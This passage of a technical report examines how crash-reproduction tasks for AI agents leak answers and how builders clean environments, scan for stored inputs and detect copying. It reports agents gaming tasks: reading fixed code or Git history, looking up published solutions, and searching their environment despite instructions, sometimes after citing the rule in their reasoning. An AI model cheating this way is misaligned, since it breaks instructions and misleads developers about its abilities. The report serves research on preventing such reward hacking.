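Disclosure rules shorten the window further. Wang and colleagues used only bugs patched at least three months earlier, so that the benchmark wouldn't help attackers. A builder who followed the same rule in early December 2026, with a base model whose training data ended in June, could use little more than two months of bugs.

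The set of bugs must also be replaced for each new base model, which may have memorized the old ones from its training data. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's stated cutoff is November 2025, so a bug disclosed in February 2026 would pass a filter for that model but not for a successor trained on data up to June 2026.

These limits make recent bugs more useful for testing than for training. A developer could train on older bugs, accept that the model may remember some of them, and then test on recent ones whether it can still build inputs for bugs it hasn't seen. Dates can also keep the two sets separate. Yang and colleagues drew training tasks partly from ARVO and tested the model on CyberGym, which takes most of its bugs from ARVO. Training only on bugs disclosed before a fixed date and testing only on later ones would prevent direct overlap, as long as duplicates of a bug stayed in the same set.

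Yang and colleagues also used a filter that doesn't depend on dates. For tasks built from CVE records, they dropped any that existing models could solve by generating the input directly. This should remove many reproducers that those models can recall, even when the publication date is uncertain. It also removes easy tasks that a model could solve without recalling a reproducer, and it may miss a reproducer that only the model being trained has memorized.

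Date filters do not address solution contamination. A bug disclosed last week can still have its reproducer in a test folder, a ready-made image or a corpus newer than the code. An agent with network access can also look up the answer. In *MobileCybench*, agents consulted public security advisories in at least 4 of 124 successful runs. All four involved an app whose vulnerability was older than the model's cutoff, but the same search would work for a new bug once somebody published an advisory.

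## Removing stored reproducers and blocking look-ups

A task builder has to delete copies of the crashing input inside the environment and block access to those outside it to stop an agent from copying the input during an attempt. *MiMo-V2.6* contains the fullest public account of this work, but it mostly describes coding tasks, in which the agent repairs a bug and the project's tests check the repair. Some steps therefore need adapting for crash tasks.

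### Xiaomi's cleaning rounds

Xiaomi built training examples from shortcuts that its own models had taken. In one rollout, a model asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the fixed code. In other rollouts, the model downloaded the repaired file from Astropy's public repository, cloned the latest version of the plotting library Matplotlib, or read the change history of a Django bug report. In the training examples, the model recognizes its mistake and goes back to working from the task description. Xiaomi reports that this improved the model's alignment but gives no figures.

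Preparing an environment starts with deleting what the build left behind. Builders often compile a project with the reference fix applied, which can leave traces of the fix. Xiaomi removes build logs, test outputs, leftover patches and compiled files that the project generated. It also cleans caches, including those outside the project's folder, but keeps third-party dependencies so the agent can rebuild the project offline.

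In a crash task, checking that the reproducer works can similarly leave a copy of the input in a temporary folder, a crash log, or a core dump. A core dump is a snapshot of the program's memory and may contain the whole input.

Agents sometimes read files that a setup script leaves behind. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests, the setup script sometimes left backup copies of the files it had patched. Agents read these backups in 383 of 4,800 workspaces (8%). The team changed the script to delete the backups and reran 672 workspaces. Reading the backups had no detectable effect on scores, but this may not hold for reproducers, because a reproducer is already a complete answer, while an agent that reads a backup still has to write a test.

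Xiaomi next removes all Git commits after the one where the task starts, along with the branches and tags that point to them. Models can exploit this history if it is left in. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the developers of the coding benchmark DeepSWE, which attributed 18–25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro to exploits of the Git history.

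Xiaomi then isolates the container from the network so that the agent can't reach published fixes or other versions of the package. Builders sometimes leave a package server available for installing tools, but on a crash task this could also leak the reproducer, because a newer source release of the target project may include it as a regression test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models searched outside systems for stored benchmark solutions during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

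After this preparation, Xiaomi ran a "hack agent" to search for remaining leaks. It gave the agent examples from its early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project. The agent tried these routes and found many new ones that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that the cleaning didn't cover. Xiaomi cleaned the environments again, tightened access and reran the agent, which exposed further weaknesses. Xiaomi repeated this process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

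A final round with no findings is strong evidence against leaks that the agent is reasonably good at finding. If m leaks remain and the agent finds each one with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it finds none is

(1 − q)ᵐ

With 20 leaks and q = 0.2, this is about 1%. But q is close to zero for a kind of leak that the agent doesn't look for, so an empty round is almost no evidence that such leaks are absent. The model in training may also become better at finding leaks than the hack agent was. Xiaomi therefore kept auditing rollouts during training, and the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%.

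### Whether the vulnerability tasks got the same treatment

Xiaomi doesn't say whether its vulnerability tasks went through these rounds. Some of its wording is general enough to include them, such as the statements that it cut the Git history "for every task" and that the hack agent ended up with no exploit in "any of the environments". But the passage on cleaning opens with coding tasks, and all five shortcuts that Xiaomi illustrates come from code repair. Xiaomi describes the source code, harness and crash check for the vulnerability tasks, but doesn't mention removing test inputs, seed corpora or the recorded reproducer.

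Xiaomi probably avoids some stored reproducers anyway, because it checks out each project at "the reported commit", presumably the version that OSS-Fuzz was testing when it found the crash. CyberGym uses the last version before the fix, which can be much later. Starting from the earlier version excludes any regression test that developers added between the report and the fix. It doesn't exclude reproducers from earlier reports of the same bug, or a newer corpus that the build downloads.

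Xiaomi has also released about 1,000 vulnerability tasks for other developers to train on, again without mentioning whether it removed stored reproducers. Training on these tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on an internal benchmark from 31.3 to 47.0. The benchmark follows the same task distribution as the training set, so if stored reproducers were common in one, they would probably be common in the other, and copying could explain part of the gain. There is no evidence that this happened. Qwen3.5-9B, the model Xiaomi started from, scored only 5.7, so it copied successfully in at most about 6% of attempts, but later training could have taught it to copy more often. Since the tasks are public, other researchers could check them for stored reproducers.

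Even if Xiaomi applied every cleaning step for coding tasks to its crash tasks, the starting code could still contain the reproducer. Cutting later commits, cleaning caches and blocking the network would not remove that file. Repair tasks don't have this problem, because starting code that contained the fix would have no bug to repair. Storing a crashing input, however, doesn't stop the program from crashing on it. The hack agent might find the reproducer, but only if it ran the project's test files.

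### Deleting files by name

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest documented procedure for security tasks. In this benchmark, one agent hides a bug in a C or C++ library and writes a program that triggers it. A second agent reviews the code and must not see that program.

Before each review, the benchmark's software deletes every file that Git doesn't track. It then searches by name for remaining reproducers, reference inputs, crash logs, core dumps and build folders. It removes all other branches and tags, deletes Git's log of earlier states and runs Git's garbage collection. Garbage collection is needed because Git can keep a commit's contents after every reference to it is gone, and an agent can recover them. A separate check then tests each condition again, and if it fails, the software repeats the cleaning. The review can't start until the environment passes.

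Yang, Lee and colleagues note that the check covers only known leak channels. File names are a good way to identify files that the benchmark's own software creates, but they work poorly in a project's test folder, where developers may have named a reproducer after an issue number or just "sample7".

*RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, is stricter about history. It deletes the hidden Git folder and creates a new repository with a single commit. It also sets every file's timestamp to January 1, 2000, so that an agent can't tell which files changed recently. Xiaomi's approach keeps old commits, which can show an agent how developers fixed similar bugs but may also contain a reproducer that the project once stored and later moved elsewhere. A builder who keeps the history should therefore search old versions of files for reproducers as well as current ones.

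Files can also be excluded by origin. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes an automated bug-finding system that took part in a competition. Its developers collected seeds from more than 400 open-source projects and state that they included no crashing seeds from any round of the competition. This rule excludes reproducers for the competition's own bugs, but the collection also draws on OSS-Fuzz corpora, which can contain reproducers for other bugs.

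### A replay scan

Running a file through the harness is a more reliable test than its name or origin. No one appears to have documented a full replay scan of a task environment, but a builder could construct one from existing tools:

1. List every file that the agent can read, inside and outside the project's folder. Unpack archives and extract old file versions from Git.
2. Drop exact duplicates, and files that belong to the standard operating system image.
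3. Run each remaining file through the pre-patch harness, with the same sanitizer and time limit as the reward.
4. Compare the signature of each crash with the recorded one.
5. Delete the matching files, including the copies in archives and in the Git history.
6. Rebuild the environment, then confirm that the recorded reproducer, which the builder keeps elsewhere, still crashes the program in the same way.
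7. Scan again, and repeat until no file matches.

If F is the set of files, b⁻ the pre-patch build and s* the recorded signature, each pass deletes the set

L = { f ∈ F : sig(b⁻, f) = s* }

and the process ends when L is empty. One pass isn't enough because the build can bring a deleted file back, for example by downloading the seed corpus again.

The test in step 4 should depend on the reward. With an any-crash reward, every file that crashes the program is a leak. With a before-and-after reward, the builder also runs the crashing files on the post-patch build and deletes those that no longer crash it. This extra run is also worthwhile with a signature reward, because a file that triggers the target bug in a different function earns nothing unmodified, but an agent might need to change only a few bytes to make it match the signature.

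An empty result could also mean the scan is broken. To check, the builder can put the recorded reproducer in a test folder under a neutral name and confirm that the scan finds it. Mix-ups with reproducers do happen. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested the wrong proof of concept until a correction in April 2026, and the institute declared all earlier results invalid.

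A replay scan takes little computing time. If each file takes 0.1 seconds, the median project in the CyberGym-E2E benchmark by Shi and colleagues, with 1,811 files, would take about three minutes, and the largest, with 36,695, about an hour. At three minutes each, 20,000 tasks would need 1,000 hours of processor time, or about 16 hours on a machine with 64 cores. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, so a scan of this size would add very little to the cost.

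The real time could be several times longer, because those file counts cover only the code, and one seed archive can contain thousands more inputs. Some harnesses are also slow, as Bitcoin Core's were. Later passes are quicker because the builder can skip unchanged files if the harness hasn't changed either.

Existing fuzzers can help find stored reproducers. AFL++'s *Env Variables*, a list of settings for a widely used fuzzer, includes one that records each crashing seed as a new crash, along with the seed's file name. Other settings make the fuzzer skip crashing seeds or refuse to start. A builder could copy every file from an environment into the seed folder and use AFL++ to identify those that cause a crash. The builder would still have to check which crashes come from the target bug.

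The scan should also include the grader's own files. In CyberGym-E2E, the validation script that the agent runs reads from the /config and /data folders, and a replay scan could check that neither holds the withheld reproducer. Shi and colleagues advise benchmark builders to "sanitize data leakage sources" but don't describe a scan of their own.

### Inputs that a replay scan misses

A replay scan finds a reproducer only if it is stored as a file in the format the harness expects. A regression test may instead contain the input as a list of byte values, a text string or a block of base64. Running the test's source file through the harness would probably not cause a crash, but an agent could extract the bytes in one step.

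A builder can deal with some of these cases by extracting every long string and byte array from the source code and running each one as a separate file. The builder can also search the environment for the recorded reproducer's bytes in plain, hexadecimal and base64 form. This search finds copies of that file but not other inputs that trigger the same bug.

Some harnesses use part of the input for settings. Suppose a harness for an image library reads the first two bytes to choose its options and treats the rest as the image. A crashing image in the test folder lacks those two bytes, so the harness misreads it and the scan passes it as safe. An agent that has read the harness would know to add them. To catch such files, the builder can also test each one with a few common option values in front, which adds one run per value for each file.

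Stored inputs that crash the program only after a small edit are harder to find. For example, a file left over from an incomplete fix may be one byte away from causing a crash. The builder could run a fuzzer for a few minutes with the stored files as seeds, then for the same time with an empty seed. If only the first run finds the target bug, the stored files help. But good format samples also help a fuzzer, so this test can't separate near-copies of the reproducer from ordinary samples, and there may be no clear boundary between them. Deleting every file that helps would also remove material an honest agent needs.

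Crashes that depend on timing or on the contents of uninitialized memory may not occur on every run. Running each file several times would catch more of them. If a file crashes the program on 30% of runs, the chance of missing the crash is 70% with one run and 17% with five.

Scanning an environment for one bug's reproducer also doesn't show whether it contains the reproducer for a different task. A later version of a project may store the reproducer for an earlier bug, and a model that trains on both versions could read it in one task and memorize it for the other. *CyberDual* addresses a similar problem with fixes by admitting a task only if its code doesn't contain the fix for another task. For crash tasks, a builder could scan each environment against the recorded signatures of all the project's bugs in the training set. This would add almost no computing time, because each file still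 runs only once per harness.

### What deletion can break

Deleting every test folder and seed corpus would avoid the need for scanning, but it would also remove files that agents use legitimately, as in the GraphicsMagick case. For a complicated or poorly documented format, a valid sample may save the agent hours of reading code. Without samples, a task meant to test vulnerability analysis could mostly test whether the model remembers the file format.

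A replay scan deletes far fewer files, but a crashing file it deletes may be the project's only example of a rare feature. In that case, the builder can replace it with a valid file that uses the same feature without crashing the program. If a later version of the project has such a file, the builder can copy it after running it through the scan.

Deleting files can also break the build, because many projects list their test files by name. An empty placeholder with the same name fixes this, but the name may describe the bug, and an empty file among working samples shows the agent that somebody removed something. Editing the list of tests avoids both problems but takes more work for each project.

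Tasks graded with the project's tests need the deleted files back at the end. *RepoClean* removes the grading tests from the agent's environment, stores them separately and restores them only in an isolated container for the final evaluation. CyberGym-E2E could do the same with the developer tests that check the agent's patch. The agent could still run the remaining tests while it worked, but it would not learn until the end whether its patch broke a hidden one.

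### Keeping the answer in another container

A builder can also deny the agent access to some files instead of deleting them. The UK AI Security Institute's four-container version of CyberGym, which runs on the institute's Inspect evaluation software, does this with two separate networks.

| Container | Purpose | Network |
|---|---|---|
| default | The agent works here | Public |
| cybergym | Receives inputs and passes them to the programs | Public and private |
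| cybergym-vulnerable | Runs the pre-patch build | Private |
| cybergym-fixed | Runs the post-patch build | Private |

"Public" here means the network that the agent shares with the container receiving its inputs, not the internet. When the agent submits a file, the cybergym container passes it to the programs through a data store that the agent's container can't reach. The scorer submits inputs the same way.

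The agent can't install new software, but its container includes some security tools. With this layout, GPT-4.1 reproduced 11.6% of the bugs, compared with the 9.4% that Wang and colleagues reported for their best agent with the same model. The two runs used different agent software, so the difference is only weak evidence of the layout's effect, but the isolation clearly didn't make the tasks unworkable.

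This layout doesn't help if the reproducer is in the source code that the agent receives, so a builder would still need a replay scan. The agent also loses access to the compiled program, which Xiaomi's agents can use for debugging. A builder could combine the two approaches by compiling the program in one container and copying only the harness, its libraries and the scanned source code into the agent's container. Mistakes would be easier to notice than when a builder deletes files, because a file that the builder forgot to copy usually causes an error, while one that the builder forgot to delete stays available to the agent without causing an error.

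### Telling the model not to look

Builders also instruct agents not to look up answers. CyberGym-E2E, for example, tells agents in its prompt that fetching outside information is cheating and will invalidate their solution. Such instructions are easy to add, but agents don't always follow them.

Kouremetis and colleagues, of the security company Dreadnode, tested how instructions not to cheat affected 22 models from seven providers. Each model had a command line and web search, and attempted 23 capture-the-flag challenges from the Cybench benchmark under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure even for a correct flag.

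The team used a language model and pattern matching to audit all 1,518 attempts, and people reviewed the unresolved cases. The team counted an attempt as cheating if the model searched for a published solution or looked for the answer in its own environment, even if the search failed. The results below leave out 23 attempts by Grok 4.20 under the standard prompt, because most attempts in that run ended without the model doing anything.

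| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Challenges passed | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Attempts with web look-ups | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts with searches of the environment | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The instructions greatly reduced web look-ups but not searches of the environment. Seven models that had not searched their environment under the baseline prompt did so under the severe one. These searches are more relevant to crash tasks than web look-ups are, because a stored reproducer is a local file. In seven attempts under the severe prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

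The models could evidently solve many of the challenges without the look-ups. Among the 21 models with results for both prompts, passes that involved cheating fell from 75 with the baseline prompt to 30 with the standard prompt, while total passes barely changed, from 205 to 204.

The differences between individual models are less reliable, because each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance could change a model's result by about four challenges out of 23. A blog version of *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) said that anti-cheating prompts had increased cheating in four models, but the full paper treats such increases as indistinguishable from noise. Instructions may also work better on other tasks. The paper cites *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, where stricter instructions reduced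 cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%.

Even a low rate of cheating can affect training, because the model attempts each task many times. Under the severe prompt, 11 of 506 attempts, or 2.2%, passed with the help of cheating. If crash tasks had the same rate and rollouts were independent, the chance that a group of 16 contained at least one such pass would be

1 − (1 − 0.022)¹⁶ ≈ 0.30

Cheating would probably cluster on certain tasks, so it would appear in fewer groups but more often within each of them. On a task that no rollout solves honestly, training would reinforce only the rollouts that ignored the instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend instructions as a first layer on top of environmental controls, and Xiaomi used them that way, alongside its cleaning and network isolation.

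## Paying only for crashes the stored inputs do not already cause

Deleting old reproducers also removes material that security researchers use to find new bugs. A developer who wants a model to learn to use them the same way can leave the files in place and reward only crashes that no known input already causes.

### Old bugs as starting points

The practice is older than language models. *Fuzzing with Code Fragments* (Holler, Herzig and Zeller, 2012) introduced LangFuzz, which tests language interpreters with programs built from pieces of existing code, using a grammar to keep them valid. Some of that code comes from programs that had made an interpreter misbehave before. Within three months, LangFuzz found 105 new severe vulnerabilities in Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter. It has now found more than 2,600 bugs in JavaScript interpreters, according to The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Input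 Fragments*.

Google Project Zero (2024) gave a similar job to Big Sleep, a language-model agent developed with Google DeepMind. Attackers often exploit variants of bugs that developers have already patched, so the team showed the agent recent changes to the SQLite database and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. In one run, the agent started from the test that came with a patch. The test needed an extension that the agent's build lacked, so the agent rewrote it around a built-in table and triggered a different bug, a write before the start of a buffer. The team then fuzzed for 150 CPU-hours without finding the same bug. The team concluded that a fuzzer would find it quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing input.

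*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) applied the idea on a larger scale with AFuzz, a system of agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Each run starts from an old security bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, including its reproducer where one is available. One agent works out the root cause, and others look for places where the same mistake could occur and write inputs to test them. In about a month, AFuzz went through roughly 750 old bugs and found 40 bugs, three of which duplicated known ones.

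In one case, the old bug was in Maglev, one of V8's compilers, which stored the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits. A JavaScript function with about 65,500 local variables pushed the count past the limit. AFuzz found the same mistake in a different compiler, Turboshaft, and triggered it from WebAssembly with two branch tables of 33,000 entries each. The two reproducers are in different languages, so small edits to the first would not have produced the second.

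The old bugs seem to have helped. With about $1,000 of model use at each of three effort settings, AFuzz found nine bugs in total. Without the old bugs and the agent that analysed them, it found two. These counts are small, so chance could explain part of the difference.

Big Sleep and AFuzz both searched current code, where developers had normally fixed the old bug, so resubmitting its reproducer would have achieved nothing. Training could use current code too, but new bugs are rare there. The nine in AFuzz's comparison cost about $330 each to find, and most groups of 16 rollouts would probably contain no success to learn from. Old builds contain many more bugs that a model could find, but the stored reproducers still crash those builds.

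### Copies, edits and variants

An agent can submit a stored reproducer unchanged, edit it and trigger the same bug, or use it to reach a different bug. Which of these to reward depends on what the developer wants the agent to learn.

| Use of a stored reproducer | Reproducing a described bug | Finding new bugs | Testing whether a fix is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit it unchanged | No | No | No, a script can do this |
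| Edit it and trigger the same bug | No | No | Yes |
| Use it to trigger a different bug | Yes, if that is the described bug | Yes, if nobody has recorded that bug | No |

The number of changed bytes doesn't reliably show which row applies, because a one-byte change can send the program into a different faulty function and a complete rewrite can still trigger the original bug. Editing a reproducer for the same bug gets no reward in the first two columns because the stored file already gets the program to the faulty code, which is the hard part. The last column covers incomplete patches, like the 18 that Wang and colleagues found in CyberGym. In that column, the developer wants the model to be able to get around the fix.

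### The novelty rule

For open-ended search, a developer can turn this into an automatic reward. The builder first runs every stored file and every public reproducer for the project on the build that the agent will attack, using a replay scan, and records the signature of each crash. If F is the set of stored files, P the set of public inputs and b the build, the known signatures are

K = { sig(b, f) : f ∈ F ∪ P and f crashes b }

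and a submission x earns

r(x) = 1 if x crashes b and sig(b, x) ∉ K, otherwise 0

If the stored inputs include public ones, the rule also excludes reproducers the model has memorized. The builder has to collect the public inputs, but the agent never needs to see them.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* describes a similar check within a single run. The benchmark keeps a set of the crash signatures a model has already triggered and returns the verdict "new" only if a signature is reproducible and not yet in the set. A builder could use the same code and fill the set in advance with the signatures of crashes the stored inputs cause. In group-based training, each rollout would need its own copy of the set. Otherwise, its reward would depend on whether another rollout reached the same crash first. AIxCC, the competition the *ATLANTIS* system was built for, also awarded points according to the uniqueness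 of the vulnerabilities found.

The rule doesn't work for tasks that ask the model to reproduce a described bug. With a signature reward, only a crash with the target's signature earns a reward. If a stored file already causes that crash, the signature is in K and no submission can earn a reward. Those tasks still need the stored reproducer removed.

Suppose an invented image library has three known crashes:

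| Known input | Error type | Function |
|---|---|---|
| issue-412.png, in the test folder | heap-buffer-overflow | read_palette |
| A file in the seed corpus | heap-buffer-overflow | decode_row |
| A public OSS-Fuzz reproducer | stack-overflow | parse_chunk |

An agent makes four submissions:

| Submission | Crash | Reward | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of issue-412.png | heap-buffer-overflow in read_palette | 0 | Yes |
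| The same file, edited so that another function uses the oversized palette | heap-buffer-overflow in copy_palette | 1 | No, it is the same bug |
| A new file whose text comment the program frees and then reads | heap-use-after-free in print_text | 1 | Yes |
| A new file with an invalid colour depth, which triggers an unrecorded bug | heap-buffer-overflow in decode_row | 0 | No, it is a new bug |

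The rule handles the copy and the text comment correctly. But it wrongly rewards the edited file, because the same bug can produce more than one signature, and wrongly gives no reward for the last file, because different bugs can produce the same signature.

### How often signatures mislead

Rewarding the same bug twice is the more common error in fuzzing data. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, the nine cxxfilt bugs produced 595 different signatures, each made from the top three entries of the stack trace. The most common bug produced 362 of them. If a project had stored one reproducer for that bug, the other 361 signatures would still have counted as new. About 16% of all signatures belonged to more than one bug, and one bug shared every signature with other bugs, so the rule could have left it unrewarded every time.

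A longer signature is less likely to merge different bugs but more likely to count one bug twice. In an example from Klees and colleagues, a function corrupts a string, and the program crashes two calls later. Two different functions call the faulty one. A signature of three functions correctly treats both crashes as one bug, while a signature of five includes the callers and counts two. A signature of two leaves out the faulty function, so any other bug that corrupts the same string looks identical. Xiaomi's signature is short, with only the error type and a single function, so it should produce fewer false discoveries but more wrong refusals.

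The size of the problem varies greatly between programs. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that groups crashes only if their stack traces match exactly. The tool divided crashes from 50 bugs in 14 programs into 1,213 groups. Eight bugs in xmllint, an XML tool, accounted for 825 of these groups, and one bug in exif accounted for 121. For two other programs with one bug each, the tool made one group per program. A builder can therefore check a project's known duplicates before deciding whether signatures are good enough for that project.

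An unedited input can also produce a different crash signature from one run to the next. When a program runs out of stack space in a cycle of functions that call each other, it may stop in a different function each time, so a copied reproducer could earn the reward by luck. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* describes using repeated runs to detect such crashes, which receive a separate verdict. A builder should also replay the stored files several times and add every resulting signature to the set of known crashes.

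Memory corruption can make separate bugs crash in the same place. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for testing fuzzers on device firmware, includes two overflows in different buffers that overwrite the same function pointer. The program crashes only when it later uses the pointer, so both crashes occur at the same location. A sanitizer would usually stop the program at the overflow, which makes this less of a problem for OSS-Fuzz tasks.

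Wrongly withholding a reward wastes a good rollout and, if it happens often, discourages the model from searching near known bugs, where variants tend to be. Wrongly rewarding a crash teaches the model that it can alter a stored crashing input until the function name changes. That routine would work on many projects, so a builder who has to choose should prefer signatures that reject too many crashes over ones that reject too few.

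### Better tests for the same bug

For old builds, a builder can use later fixes to tell bugs apart, as Klees and colleagues did. The builder finds the commit at which the submitted input stops crashing the program and compares it with the commits that stopped the stored crashes. If it matches one of them, the submission probably triggers a known bug. In the image library example, this would correct both wrong verdicts if developers fixed the bugs separately. With 812 versions compiled in advance, as for cxxfilt, a binary search takes about ten runs per submission. The method gives wrong results when one commit fixes several bugs or only hides a crash. Klees and colleagues had to split one large commit into five fixes.

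GPTrace uses a language model to turn stack traces and sanitizer reports into lists of numbers, then groups crashes whose numbers are close together. It reduced the 1,213 groups to 75, much closer to the true count of 50, but still mixed different bugs together in xmllint. It also sorts a whole batch at once, so how it classifies a crash can depend on the others in the batch. That makes it better suited to checking rewards already given than to computing new ones.

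Language models can also compare crashes directly. Xiaomi rejected them as judges because their verdicts varied, but newer models have done well in a related test. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), all three judges identified the duplicates they were tested on, even though seven of the ten defects produced more than one call stack. The judges were also given 30 deliberately wrong explanations of crashes. GPT-6 Sol rejected them in all 270 queries, while Claude Opus 5 accepted one of them four times. When the majority of three answers decided each verdict, Claude Opus 5 got one of 90 wrong. To limit model calls, a developer could use such a judge only on submissions that pass the signature check.

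### Unrecorded bugs in CyberGym-E2E

CyberGym-E2E shows how often an open-ended search ends at a bug other than the recorded one. GPT-5.4 passed the crash, patch and test checks on about 606 of the 920 tasks, but its patch also stopped the recorded reproducer on only about 204. For the other 400 or so successes, the reproducer can't confirm which bug the agent found. The gap was proportionally wider for Gemini 3 Pro, whose success rate on the first 615 tasks fell from 22.6% to 5.0% when the reproducer check was added.

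Shi and colleagues count both outcomes as valid successes, even though a valid find may not be new. Counting both is fair for their purpose, because the prompt doesn't specify which vulnerability to find, and the agent has demonstrated a crash and repaired it.

Some of the 400 may not be different bugs. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches only added a check where the program crashed, without fixing the underlying defect. Such a patch can prevent the crash from the agent's input but not from the recorded one, even if both trigger the same bug.

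The successes also overlap, which the totals don't show. Ghostscript supplies 92 of the tasks, binutils 73 and FFmpeg 67, together a quarter of the benchmark. One input for a long-lived Ghostscript bug could therefore succeed on dozens of tasks. That bug could also be the one recorded for another Ghostscript task, with a reproducer that has been public for years. Running each submitted input on the project's other builds, and comparing its crash with those from the other recorded reproducers, would reveal many of these cases.

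To show that a find was new, researchers would first have to compare it with all stored and public inputs, then look for a later commit that fixed the bug. If there was no fix, they would run the input on the current version. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) includes this step in its grading and reports two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8 and one bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine that turned out to be a duplicate. In the Windows study, over two in five of the distinct bugs still crashed a build nine months newer. A bug that still crashes the current version may nonetheless be an old one, like the supposedly fixed bugs Mei and colleagues found.

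The last check is to ask the developers whether they already know about the bug. V8's own fuzzers had found one of AFuzz's three duplicates the day before Park and Yun reported it. Wang and colleagues also list 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities that they reported to open-source projects.

For training, it is enough to show that the model couldn't have copied or remembered the input. A rule that refuses every publicly known crash would also refuse independent rediscoveries, which could be most of what an agent can find on an old Ghostscript build. If the network is blocked, a builder can limit K to the stored files and the inputs published before the model's knowledge cutoff. An agent would then earn the reward for independently finding a bug that was disclosed after the cutoff.

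## Detecting copied and recalled inputs after submission

Cleaning an environment can miss a stored reproducer, and it can't remove one that the model has memorized. A developer can therefore also check how the agent arrived at its input, and withhold the reward if the agent copied or recalled it. Only submissions that pass the crash check need this. Fast checks can run on all of them, and slower ones on any that are still in doubt.

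### Comparing bytes

The check that takes the least work is comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's bytes. The developer hashes the recorded reproducer, its reduced version, the reproducers from duplicate reports and every crashing file that a replay scan found, then checks whether each submission's hash matches any of them.

Comparing hashes catches only unedited copies, because changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, and many edited copies still cause the crash. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, a benchmark for repairing vulnerabilities, ran a fuzzer on each bug for ten minutes, starting from the original reproducer. This produced a median of 33 new inputs per bug that crashed the vulnerable program but not the repaired one. If a hash comparison is the only check, training would favour changing a byte in a copied input, since the unedited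 copy earns no reward.

A similarity score catches edited copies too, but it also flags honest work. The GraphicsMagick case is a good example. In the trace that Wang and colleagues published, the agent read the parsing code and printed the start of a valid sample, input.mng, in hex. After a first attempt with an empty block failed, it built the 17-byte file that crashed the program:

| Bytes | Content | Where the agent could have got it |
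|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | The signature that opens every MNG file | The sample file |
| 9–12 | The length of the block, set to 1 | The description (under five bytes) and the failed attempt with length 0 |
| 13–16 | The name LOOP | The source code |
| 17 | A zero byte | Its own choice |

The official reproducer has the same first 16 bytes as the agent's file but ends in a space character instead of a zero byte. The two files agree on 94% of their bytes, so almost any similarity threshold would flag the agent's file as a copy. But the file format and the bug determine those 16 bytes, which are the same in every 17-byte MNG file that consists of a one-byte LOOP block. If any final byte works, an honest agent that picked one at random would reproduce the official file exactly, and so match its hash, about once in 256 attempts.

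A match between a submitted input and a known reproducer is evidence of copying only in bytes that neither the file format nor the bug determines. A developer could estimate which bytes these are by excluding those that the reproducer shares with valid samples and those that stop the crash when changed. In the GraphicsMagick case, this leaves one byte, and the two files differ there. In a 500-byte font file, it might leave hundreds, and a match on most of them would be hard to explain by chance.

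### Tracing where the bytes came from

Developers can use logs to settle many cases that a byte comparison leaves open, by recording every command the agent runs and every file its programs open or write. A plain copy is then obvious because the logs show the agent running the harness on a file from the test folder, seeing a crash, and passing the same path to the submission script. Unpacking a seed archive, extracting a file from an old commit or decoding a base64 string adds a step, but the logs record that too.

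Opening a stored reproducer doesn't prove that the agent used it. A project's test suite may open every regression input while the agent looks at none of them. In the other direction, an agent can print a reproducer in hex and type the bytes into a new file, so that no copy command appears in the log. A sensible rule would flag a submission only if three things are true:

1. The agent, or a program it ran, opened a stored file before the submission.
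2. That file crashes the program by itself.
3. The submission shares bytes with it that neither the format nor the bug dictates.

The GraphicsMagick agent would pass. It opened input.mng and probably took the signature from it, but that file appears to be an ordinary test image, and every MNG file contains the shared bytes.

*RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments in which agents rebuild existing applications, uses the same two kinds of evidence. One audit searches the logged operations for attempts to cross the evaluation's boundaries. It found some, which a code comparison alone would have missed. The other audit compares the agent's source code with the original application's, line by line, after removing boilerplate. The median overlap was under 0.1% on all four platforms, and the highest for any application was 3.2%. The logs alone couldn't have established how little of the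 original ended up in the result.

Recall leaves no trail of this kind. A model that writes a reproducer from memory puts the bytes into a command that creates the file. Honest work can look exactly the same, as when the GraphicsMagick agent made its 17-byte file with one "echo" command. In both cases, the log shows that the bytes came from the model's output and not from a file, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

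### Reviewing transcripts

Some copying is hard to detect with a rule, such as when an agent studies a reproducer and writes a script that generates an equivalent input. Detecting it requires reading the transcript, and with a thousand vulnerability rollouts per training step, language models have to do most of the reading.

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built and ran on its old evaluation logs in late 2025. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what not to. Each reviewer returns the categories that apply, the relevant message numbers, a justification and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a detection when the average confidence was at least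 5, and people then checked every case of successful cheating.

Hamin and Edelman give the share of logs in which cheating produced a successful solution:

| Benchmark | How the model succeeded | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
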